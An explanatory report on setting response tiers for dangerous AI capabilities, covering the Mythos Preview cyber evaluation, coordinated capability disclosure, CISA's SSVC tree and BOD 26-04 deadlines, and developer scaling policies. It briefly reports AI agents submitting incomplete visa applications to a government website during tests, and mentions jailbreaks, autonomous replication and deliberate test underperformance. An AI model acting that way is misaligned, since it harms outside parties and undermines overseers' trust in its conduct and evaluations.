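# Action thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities: setting response tiers and agreeing on them

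## Why dangerous capability findings need responses agreed in advance

Action thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities are conditions, set in advance, under which the people responsible for an AI model move to a stronger level of response because of new evidence about it. Developers and governments now test advanced models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. How to respond to a worrying result is much less settled. Someone must decide whether to keep watching, prepare or intervene, often quickly and often with money at stake. Computer security professionals have faced a similar problem for decades, and much of the thinking about AI thresholds borrows from them.

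On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not release to the public. To test it, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*) put the model in a container isolated from the internet, along with a program and its source code, asked it in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and left it to work. It was able to find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. One bug, in an operating system known mainly for its security, was 27 years old. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits (code that uses a vulnerability to attack) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment.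 Nobody had explicitly trained it to do this, and the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

These are the developer's own results, and outsiders could check few of them, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes of some withheld reports so that it can later prove what it had. Even if the results are right, people would still need to decide who must do what, and by when.

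When Anthropic finds an individual bug, it tells the software's maintainer and publishes the details no later than 90 plus 45 days afterwards. No comparable convention existed for the ability to find such bugs by the thousand. Anthropic chose to give selected defenders early access through a programme named Project Glasswing. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the programme included major technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. That may well have been the right decision, but it was made by one company, and a rival with the same result could have decided differently.

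### One finding, several kinds of threshold

The Mythos results are a capability finding, which is evidence from testing or use that an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. The capability is dual-use, meaning it can be used for serious harm or for defence and other benefits. Someone who finds a vulnerability in a program can patch it or exploit it, and Carlini and colleagues report that the same improvements made the model better at both.

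A response tier is a named level of response with actions, an owner and a deadline attached. One tier could be that the head of security limits the model to vetted defenders and informs the government within three days. "Take this very seriously" is not a tier, because it specifies no action, owner or deadline. Each party picks its tiers from its action space, the full set of responses open to it. Anthropic could withhold the model, while a hospital that runs vulnerable software could only patch faster or disconnect machines.

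An action threshold is the condition that moves a finding from one tier to the next. For cyber capabilities, a threshold written in advance might have been that the model takes full control of fully patched, widely used software with no human help after the first instruction. Opus 4.6 would probably have stayed below that threshold, since its success rate at writing exploits unaided was near zero. Mythos Preview would have crossed it, because it took control of ten fully patched targets in one of Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

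Capability thresholds and risk thresholds are often confused. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which new duties begin, under a developer's policy or under a law. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and size of harm, for example (with invented figures) a yearly chance of no more than one in a thousand of an attack that kills 100 people. Mythos Preview would pose a much greater risk if Anthropic published it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone could download, than if only the Glasswing partners could use it, because nobody could undo the open release. The model's ability would be the same in both cases, so it would cross a capability threshold in both or in neither. Safeguards such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and protection of the model's weights reduce the risk but leave the underlying ability more or less unchanged.

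People ultimately care about risk, but what they can test is a system's capabilities. To judge risk from those tests, they need to estimate uplift, which is how much the system improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with the tools available without it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and woke to a complete, working one. This anecdote suggests uplift, but it has no comparison group of similar engineers using older tools, and an experienced attacker might gain much less.

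### Capabilities, flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of vulnerabilities and one capability, which need different handling. Software security has an established procedure for vulnerabilities, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor privately and the public hears after the vendor has had time to fix the problem. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that this procedure fits AI models badly. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a single bad output proves little, and a repair may require retraining the model or redefining its purpose. They proposed a broader category, the flaw, for reports about models. The table gives both of their definitions alongside the other two terms.

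| Term | Meaning | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit, with damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability | The 27-year-old operating-system bug | The maintainer issues a patch |
| Flaw | Unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope | A trick prompt that gets past a model's refusals | The developer retrains the model or narrows its use |
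| Incident | An event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it | A break-in that uses an AI-written exploit | Those affected contain the damage, and the developer prevents a repeat |
| Capability | Something a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it for harm | Writing exploits unaided | Developers limit access while defenders strengthen the likely targets |

Mythos Preview was doing what its testers had asked, so its skill at exploitation is hard to call a flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition, even though nobody had trained for it. A reporting scheme for misbehaving models could therefore miss it. Flaws and dangerous capabilities can still be connected, since a jailbreak is a flaw and may be the only reason an outsider can reach a capability that the developer thought it had blocked.

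Incidents can also happen without any alarming skill. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's AI agents, during tests between May and August 2026, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, which takes no dangerous capability. The April tests, by contrast, revealed a very dangerous ability that had harmed no one. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee argued for reporting capabilities separately because incident reports arrive after the event, and the most serious events should be prevented.

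### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) set out a longer version of that idea nearly two years before Mythos Preview. The paper followed interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and universities. It adapted vulnerability disclosure to AI capabilities and limited the scheme to US companies and the US government.

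The reporting scheme has three roles. The finder, who discovers a dangerous capability, may be a developer's own test team, a contracted evaluator, an independent researcher or a government institute. The coordinator, ideally a federal office, receives the finder's report, judges how serious it is and sends it to the defenders who should act on it. Defenders include the agencies responsible for a given risk, AI companies, and outsiders such as computing providers and firms that synthesise DNA. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would initially need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

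All this routing is meant to save time. The paper argues that defenders keep their lead only while hostile actors either don't know the capability is available or can't get hold of a system that has it. A leak can reveal the capability, and stolen weights, a premature open-weight release or another developer's next model can provide access to it. Defenders don't control when any of these happens, so each day officials spend working out who is in charge shortens the lead. This seems to me the best reason for settling tiers and owners beforehand.

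(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That is the best reason for settling tiers and owners beforehand.")

O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario that closely resembles the events of April 2026. Partway through a training run, a developer discovers that its model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer reports this to the coordinator, who alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA checks the result and escalates it to the National Security Council while the developer tightens security. Agencies then use the model to find and patch holes, and when an adversary builds an equivalent a year later, its attacks achieve little. In the real case, Anthropic announced the capability publicly on the day it gave defenders access. From then on, the defenders' lead depended only on the second condition, limited access.

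The authors named four gaps between the arrangements of 2024 and a working system:

- The evaluation gap: tests were unreliable, a test for one company's model often did not transfer to another's, and people had not agreed which capabilities were dangerous.
- The reporting gap: companies feared leaks and liability, many potential whistleblowers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and voluntary reports had no clear destination.
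- The coordination gap: the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took in mandatory reports but lacked the remit and resources to distribute them across government.
- The defence gap: cyber and biological risks had natural owners among the agencies, while model autonomy and deception had none.

Response tiers can help with ownership and with disagreement about what is dangerous, but they don't help when a test misses the capability. O'Brien and colleagues did not claim to solve that problem.

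### Recommendation 4: an SSVC for capabilities

Most of what follows builds on the fourth recommendation from O'Brien and colleagues, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with developers and outside experts to develop an equivalent of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for dual-use capabilities. SSVC is a method for turning the answers to a few questions about a software flaw into a decision. Each question, called a decision point, has a short fixed list of possible answers, and the answers lead to an outcome, which in CISA's version is Track, Track*, Attend or Act. O'Brien and colleagues preferred SSVC to the better-known Common Vulnerability Scoring System because the latter produces a technical severity score, which often leaves the reader without a decision.

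Such a standard, they wrote, must settle at least three things:

1. The attributes of a capability that matter for the decision, such as potential public impact and ease of exploitation.
2. The values each attribute can take, with agreement on their rough order of magnitude.
3. The action space and the thresholds for choosing within it, where they hoped to draw on work that governments had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit.

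The second item is probably the hardest. SSVC uses words such as "low", "medium" and "high", and O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that one reader may take "high" to mean 10 expected deaths while another takes it to mean 1,000 or more. Under their own escalation rule, a report marked "high" would go to an agency working group on the first reading and to the National Security Council on the second, even though both readers had followed the standard. A severity band, which treats a range of harm such as 10 to 100 deaths as one value, removes this ambiguity, though people can still disagree about which band a finding belongs in.

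Vague definitions of dangerous capabilities also distort what companies report. In interviews, many experts independently complained that the definitions were too loose. A company that fears punishment for not reporting will report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one that doubts its legal protection will report too little.

Some of the same experts objected to relying on emergencies and sudden jumps because small gains can add up to a crisis without any single one setting off an alarm. The leap from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was hard to miss, but five modest steps to the same level might have gone unnoticed. In response, O'Brien and colleagues proposed standing working groups that could move to closer monitoring as models improved. Defining a threshold as a level of ability, rather than as a change since the last model, would also help, provided somebody keeps testing between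 the big releases.

### What became of the proposal

The scheme depended on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. O'Brien and colleagues took their working definition of dual-use capabilities from the order and used its reporting duty as their baseline. They doubted that the duty was a strong basis, because it relied on a power that governments had historically used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. They therefore asked Congress for a firmer legal power. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned in their Federation of American Scientists memo that the next administration might overturn the order.

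President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to submit safety test results that day (IAPP, *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*). In a follow-up order, he told officials to review every action that agencies had taken under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, later reused the design's finder, coordinator and defender roles for models that developers run internally, but had to propose them as a voluntary pilot. According to the paper, neither BIS nor NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a mandate to require reports of AI incidents.

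The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) provided a partial substitute on 2 June 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", which sets a capability threshold for one domain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a voluntary review that gives the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, and a clearing house for AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. These arrangements now cover part of the coordinator's job, at least for cyber risks.

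In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the order contains no public definition of a covered model and that the same official sets the standard and applies it. People who discover a dangerous capability outside the classified process cannot use a threshold they cannot see, although publishing a cyber test could guide attackers or let developers train to it. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the head of a new White House task force, said that it was working on how companies report incidents, and MeriTalk reported that mandatory reporting was under consideration. A duty to report incidents might not cover the April finding, because it harmed nobody.

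## How CISA's decision tree sorts software flaws

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University created SSVC with CISA in 2019, and in 2020 the two worked on a version for CISA's own use, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. They were addressing the problem that an organisation learns of more vulnerabilities than it can fix at once, so it has to decide which need attention now and which can wait. Organisations usually used a severity score to help them decide.

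### Why a score does not settle what to do

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of software flaws on a scale that runs up to 10. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2021), Spring, Householder and colleagues objected that CVSS gives no clear advice on what to do with a score. A hospital that sees an 8.9 still has to decide whether to interrupt its work tonight to patch the flaw or wait for the monthly update. They added that the group behind CVSS had never justified the scoring formula, either formally or with data, and cited a complaint that high scores do not predict which vulnerabilities attackers will commonly exploit.

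CVSS scores are also less exact than they look. They are meant to be accurate to within half a point, and the recommended line between "high" and "critical" is 9.0. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Spring and colleagues estimate that a flaw scored 8.9 has a 60% chance of being high and a 40% chance of being critical. CVSS has optional measures for timing and local circumstances, but most people use only the base score, which omits both. The CVSS group advises against setting priorities by the base score alone, but the US government and the payment card industry wrote that practice into their requirements.

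Spring and colleagues wanted the output to be a decision rather than a number. They kept numbers out of the inputs too. Measurement helps when good data exist and the parties agree on how to measure, and in their view vulnerability management met neither condition. They considered regression, neural networks and several other tools before choosing decision trees. A person can follow a tree question by question and see which answer led to the result. Spring and colleagues claimed only that trees were adequate, and described their own trees as hypotheses that needed testing.

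CVSS and SSVC can rank the same two vulnerabilities in opposite orders. One vulnerability could give any logged-in user of a corporate finance program full access to privileged database functions. Its CVSS score was 8.8, but under a draft SSVC tree the organisations running the program could fix it on their normal schedule. The other let an attacker record a wireless command to an insulin pump and replay it to deliver a dose. It scored only 5.3, but the draft tree put it ahead of the normal schedule. Spring and colleagues concluded only that SSVC sets priorities on different criteria, which the comparison confirms. Proving that the tree's order is better would require a record of which vulnerabilities went on to do damage.

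### Track, Track*, Attend and Act

CISA's guide to its decision tree (2022) defines four outcomes, which differ in who gets involved and how soon the organisation should fix the vulnerability.

| Outcome | Who gets involved | What they do | When to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | The staff who normally handle updates | Keep an eye on it and reassess if new information arrives | Within standard update timelines |
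| Track* | The same staff | Watch more closely, because certain characteristics could make it worse | Within standard update timelines |
| Attend | Supervisors | Ask for help or information, and perhaps publish a notice inside or outside the organisation | Sooner than standard |
| Act | Supervisors and leaders | Ask for help or information, publish a notice, and usually meet to agree a response and carry it out | As soon as possible |

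Track and Track* have the same deadline, so the asterisk adds only closer monitoring. None of the four outcomes specifies a number of days. "Standard update timelines" might mean a week in one organisation and a quarter in another, and "as soon as possible" leaves plenty of room for argument. If a response tier needs actions, an owner and a deadline, the 2022 outcomes specify the first two but give only a vague deadline.

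### The five questions

CISA's tree has five decision points.

| Decision point | What the analyst asks | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Is anyone using this now, or could they look up how to? | None; public proof of concept; active |
| Automatable | Can an attacker reliably automate the attack? | No; yes |
| Technical impact | How much control does the attacker gain? | Partial; total |
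| Mission prevalence | Do essential functions depend on the vulnerable component? | Minimal; support; essential |
| Public well-being impact | What would a compromise do to people? | Minimal; material; irreversible |

Exploitation describes a flaw's current status. CISA tells analysts not to use it as a forecast and to date their answer, because it can change quickly. "Active" requires reliable evidence, credibly reported in public, that attackers have used the exploit in the real world. A public proof of concept can be working code on a well-known website or a method so familiar that nobody needs to publish code.

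An attack counts as automatable if the attacker can automate all four of its early steps: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and triggering it. An effective barrier to any one step means the attack doesn't count. A login requirement is usually such a barrier, unless a second common vulnerability provides the login. Technical impact is judged relative to the vulnerable component, so full control of a single database program counts as "total" impact, as does a leak of passwords that give full control.

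The remaining questions concern consequences. Mission prevalence is "essential" if the component directly provides at least one function that a government body or critical infrastructure operator can't do without, even if only a few machines run it. Harm to public well-being is "material" if financial losses are likely to bankrupt several people, and "irreversible" if multiple deaths are likely or if elections or the financial grid would be destabilised. Irreversible is the highest value, so an attack that would kill five people is rated the same as one that would kill 50,000.

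CISA combines the two answers about consequences into one value. The value is "low" only if both answers are "minimal", and "high" if the answers include an essential function or irreversible harm. Of the nine possible combinations, one gives "low", three give "medium" and five give "high".

### The 36 rows

CISA's tree has 36 possible cases, because it allows three answers on exploitation, two on automation, two on technical impact and three on combined consequences. This is CISA's full table, rearranged to put three cases on each line.

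| Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Low consequences | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
| None | No | Total | Track | Track | Track* |
| None | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| None | Yes | Total | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public proof of concept | No | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
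| Public proof of concept | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Yes | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

Eighteen combinations end in Track, four in Track*, ten in Attend and four in Act. These counts don't measure how many real vulnerabilities fall into each outcome.

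All four Act cases require active exploitation. A vulnerability with high consequences must also allow either automation or total control to reach Act, and one with medium consequences must allow both. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited can't go above Attend, however severe it is, which makes the tree awkward to apply to AI capabilities that nobody has yet misused.

Take a real vulnerability, CVE-2017-5638 (CVE numbers are the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities). It was in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. According to the national database entry that Spring and colleagues quote, it allowed remote attackers to run commands of their choice by sending crafted headers, and attackers were doing so in March 2017. Suppose that a government benefits office runs its claims website on Struts. An analyst would work through the tree like this:

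1. Exploitation is active, because attackers are already using it.
2. It is automatable. CISA's guide says to expect a "yes" when an attacker can inject commands.
3. Technical impact is total, since the attacker can run anything.
4. The claims website is an essential function, so the combined consequences are high whatever the answer on public well-being.

The result is Act. It would still be Act if the website only supported essential functions and the harm to the public was no more than material, because medium consequences are enough here. It would drop to Attend only if the answers to both questions were minimal.

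The date matters more. Before anyone had published or used a way to exploit it, the same vulnerability would have been Attend for the benefits office and Track for an organisation with medium consequences. A public proof of concept would have moved the second organisation to Track*, and the first attacks would have moved both to Act, all without any change in the flaw itself.

### Missing answers and missing patches

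CISA does not allow analysts to answer "unknown" to any question. When they lack evidence, they make the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence and that later events may overturn the assumption.

The 2022 guide in effect makes "no" the default answer on automation, because analysts give that answer whenever they can't sketch a plausible route through all four steps. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, does the opposite and tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. The default matters because changing the answer from "no" to "yes", with everything else in CISA's table fixed, raises the outcome in 8 of 18 comparisons, including 5 of the 6 where exploitation is active.

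Answers can also go out of date, so Spring and colleagues suggest rechecking exploitation every day, an exploit's usefulness to attackers every six months and its effect on public safety every year. Technical impact should never need rechecking. These intervals are rules of thumb, and organisations can choose others.

Analysts also record mitigation status, which covers whether a remedy is publicly available, how disruptive it would be to apply, and whether it is a proper fix or a workaround. Mitigation status doesn't affect the outcome, which is sensible because a vulnerability is no less urgent when it is hard to fix. A vulnerability with an easy patch and one with no patch can both be rated Act, although responding to them will involve very different work. The drawback is that an organisation can't tell from the outcome alone what it can do.

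### Other parties, other outcomes

CISA's tree is one of several. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles vulnerability reports at the same Carnegie Mellon institute, maintains separate models for three parties. Its *What is SSVC?* describes them as suppliers, who distribute software; deployers, who run it and apply the fixes; and coordinators, who receive reports and decide whether the response needs their help.

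| Party | Outcomes, least urgent first | What the party asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle, Immediate | Exploitation, usefulness to attackers, technical impact, public safety |
| Deployer | Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle, Immediate | Exploitation, exposure of the system, automation, harm to people and to the organisation's mission |
| Coordinator | Decline, Track, Coordinate | Whether the report is public and credible, whether the suppliers know and are responding, how many there are, usefulness to attackers, public safety |

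"Defer" means doing nothing at present, though many organisations will still want a fix within perhaps 90 days. "Scheduled" means doing the work in normal hours with normal resources. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next available opportunity, with extra resources if necessary. "Immediate" means using all available resources and possibly halting normal operations.

A coordinator decides whether to take on a case. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* explains that the centre normally declines a report that is already public, or one where nobody has tried to contact a supplier. It makes an exception when a case involves several suppliers, a very useful exploit and a significant threat to public safety. For a coordinator, "Track" means receiving information and taking no visible action, whereas CISA's "Track" still comes with advice to patch on the usual schedule.

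The insulin pump example shows why these differences are useful. Spring and colleagues imagined a hospital that gives the pumps to patients. Recording and replaying wireless traffic is a well-known method, so exploitation is rated as public proof of concept. Exposure is rated small because an attacker nearly always has to be close to the patient. But a pump that attackers can misuse defeats an essential function of the hospital, and a bad dose can kill within hours, so the hospital should fix the flaw out of cycle.

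In CISA's table, a vulnerability with a public proof of concept is rated no higher than Track* if attackers can't automate the exploit and would gain only partial control, even when the consequences are high. CISA would recommend fixing it within standard timelines, though the hospital should treat it as urgent. Both answers are reasonable, because the hospital is responsible for the patients wearing the pumps, while CISA must set priorities across governments and critical infrastructure.

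CERT/CC encourages organisations to set their own outcomes based on how much risk they will tolerate. It discourages them from changing the existing decision points, because people who share a vocabulary can compare answers even when they respond to a flaw differently.

### How well analysts agreed

A shared vocabulary is only useful if people apply it the same way. Spring and colleagues tested this on drafts of the first SSVC trees. Six analysts each assessed nine vulnerabilities twice, once as a supplier and once as a deployer. They all used the same information sheets, so the test measured how they understood the questions rather than how they searched for facts. They answered alone, then met to discuss their disagreements, and could change their answers before the final calculation.

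The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for groups of raters that corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose analysts agree 70% of the time and random answers would agree 40% of the time. The analysts' agreement is 30 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 60, so kappa is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

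| What the analysts judged | Kappa | Widest gap between two analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.807 | 1 step of a possible 2 |
| Technical impact | 0.679 | 1 of 1 |
| Exposure | 0.480 | 1 of 2 |
| Value to the supplier's portfolio | 0.257 | 1 of 1 |
| Mission impact | 0.146 | 2 of 4 |
| Safety impact | 0.122 | 2 of 4 |
| Final result for deployers | 0.295 | 2 of 3 |
| Final result for suppliers | 0.226 | 1 of 3 |

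Analysts agreed well on whether anyone was exploiting a vulnerability and fairly well on how much control it gave an attacker. Their agreement on how much harm would follow was little better than chance.

Some features of the test make these figures look worse than they should. Kappa treats a near miss as a complete disagreement, and mission and safety each had five possible answers, which leaves more room to differ. For the final results, the researchers treated each analyst's whole path through the tree as one label, so two people who differed on a single question counted as disagreeing entirely. Other features make the figures look better than they should. Five of the six analysts had co-written the method, most of their experience came from the same organisation, and the researchers calculated kappa after the analysts had talked. Spring and colleagues called the results "encouraging,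 though not conclusive". That seems generous for the final results, since they wanted a reliable standard to approach a kappa of 1.

They made about ten changes afterwards. They dropped the question about portfolio value, moved exploitation to the front and clarified several definitions, but they did not repeat the agreement test on the revised wording. The pilot did not cover CISA's tree either. CISA offers three answers on each question about consequences instead of the draft's five, which may make agreement easier. Still, moving from low to high consequences changes the outcome in 11 of 12 comparisons in CISA's table.

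### Deadlines in days: Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaces the vague timelines with fixed ones for federal civilian agencies. The directive is compulsory for these agencies but does not cover national security systems. Under the previous rule, the only test was whether a vulnerability was in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Tenable, explains that agencies had 14 days to fix a listed vulnerability if its identifier dated from after 2021, and six months if it was older.

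CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets urgency by four yes-or-no variables:

- Asset exposure: is the vulnerable machine publicly exposed?
- Catalogue status: is the vulnerability on the list of those known to be exploited?
- Exploit automation: can an attacker automate every step?
- Technical impact: does the attacker gain total control, or only partial?

Four such variables give 16 combinations. The table below follows InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, a vendor's copy of the directive, and Tenable's guide supplies the lowest case.

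| Catalogue and exposure | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
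| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days and forensic triage |

Every combination with at least three of the four aggravating answers gets a three-day deadline. Forensic triage means checking whether an intruder has already compromised the machine, and "next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. On a machine that isn't exposed, a listed vulnerability giving total control gets three days only if the attack is also automatable. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* supports the table on this point, but Tenable states that a listed vulnerability giving total control always gets three days.

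The directive drops the 2022 tree's questions about mission prevalence and public well-being, the kind of questions on which the pilot's analysts had agreed least. CISA publishes the answers on catalogue status, automation and technical impact for each vulnerability, so agencies only have to work out whether their machines are exposed. Two agencies should therefore reach the same deadline far more often. The tradeoff is that a server used to pay benefits and one that hosts a staff newsletter can get the same deadline, although an agency is free to fix the first one sooner.

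A vulnerability also no longer has to be actively exploited to get the most urgent deadline. An unlisted vulnerability gets three days if the machine is exposed and an attacker can automate the attack and take total control. Some mitigations can now change a deadline, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet is one of them. Disconnecting the machine would extend the unlisted vulnerability's deadline from three days to 60, but a listed one with the same characteristics would stay at three days.

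### CISA's reasons, and whether agencies can comply

CISA argued that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw it fixes, and that agencies should concentrate on the highest risks instead of treating all vulnerabilities alike. CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop also cited Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix had risen to 43 days.

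Those figures show why CISA wanted faster repairs, but also how far organisations are from a three-day standard. CISA says few vulnerabilities will need to be fixed that quickly. At a large agency it analysed, just 1% fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reports. This is the best evidence that the scheme is workable, but it covers only one agency and comes from the body that wrote the directive. An agency with more public-facing systems could have many more urgent vulnerabilities.

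The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It noted that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or mitigation already exists, and that the guidance does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The Linux vendor CIQ, in *Three days to remediate*, reads the deadline as running from the catalogue entry or the agency's own detection, whichever comes first, even if no patch is available. Agencies with severe difficulty can contact CISA about special cases.

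IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) adds that the windows are shorter than those of most mature companies and run in calendar days. If a vulnerability is listed on a Friday evening, most of its three days could pass before staff return on Monday. The recommended forensic work is also demanding. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the guidance, a team should establish within two hours of a listing whether it needs to investigate. It should then preserve evidence and patch within a day of the listing, and produce a report by the end of the third day.

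As of early October 2026, the deadlines have not yet taken effect. According to FedRAMP, agency policies had to support ongoing repairs by 7 August, and agencies must meet the new timelines from 7 December, 180 days after the directive's issue. Cloud providers that miss the December date can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027. Recent catalogue entries may already reflect the new urgency. ComplianceHub (2026) describes a batch of six in August, two with three-day deadlines and four with two-week deadlines. It will not be clear until after December whether agencies can meet such deadlines across all their systems.

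## The tiers developers have set for themselves

Several AI developers have written capability thresholds into voluntary safety policies, and anyone who designs common tiers will have to start from these. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first version the same year. A model can reach a developer's top tier on test results alone, before anyone has misused it, whereas a software flaw can't reach the top outcome in CISA's 2022 decision tree until attackers are using it. But what the developer must do next is often vague and sometimes depends on its competitors.

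### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways.

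In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing the individual steps.

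At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, since someone could steal an unreleased model or the model could do damage during a test. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for Critical.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these decisions.

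OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

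*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that OpenAI does not state how much assurance its safeguards must provide and had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The halt rule partly addresses the missing response, because OpenAI is supposed to stop development until it has one. The objection about assurance is harder to answer, because two teams could look at the same safeguards and disagree about whether the risk is "sufficiently" small.

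The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that it could handle them through rules on model behaviour and political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society must deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI. Several other risks, including autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance in tests, are in a research category for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and evaluations.

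### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic calls the two chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, although the policy does not use these labels.

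| Threshold | What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep or improve current protections, including filters on dangerous requests, vetted exemptions and jailbreak testing | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
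| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
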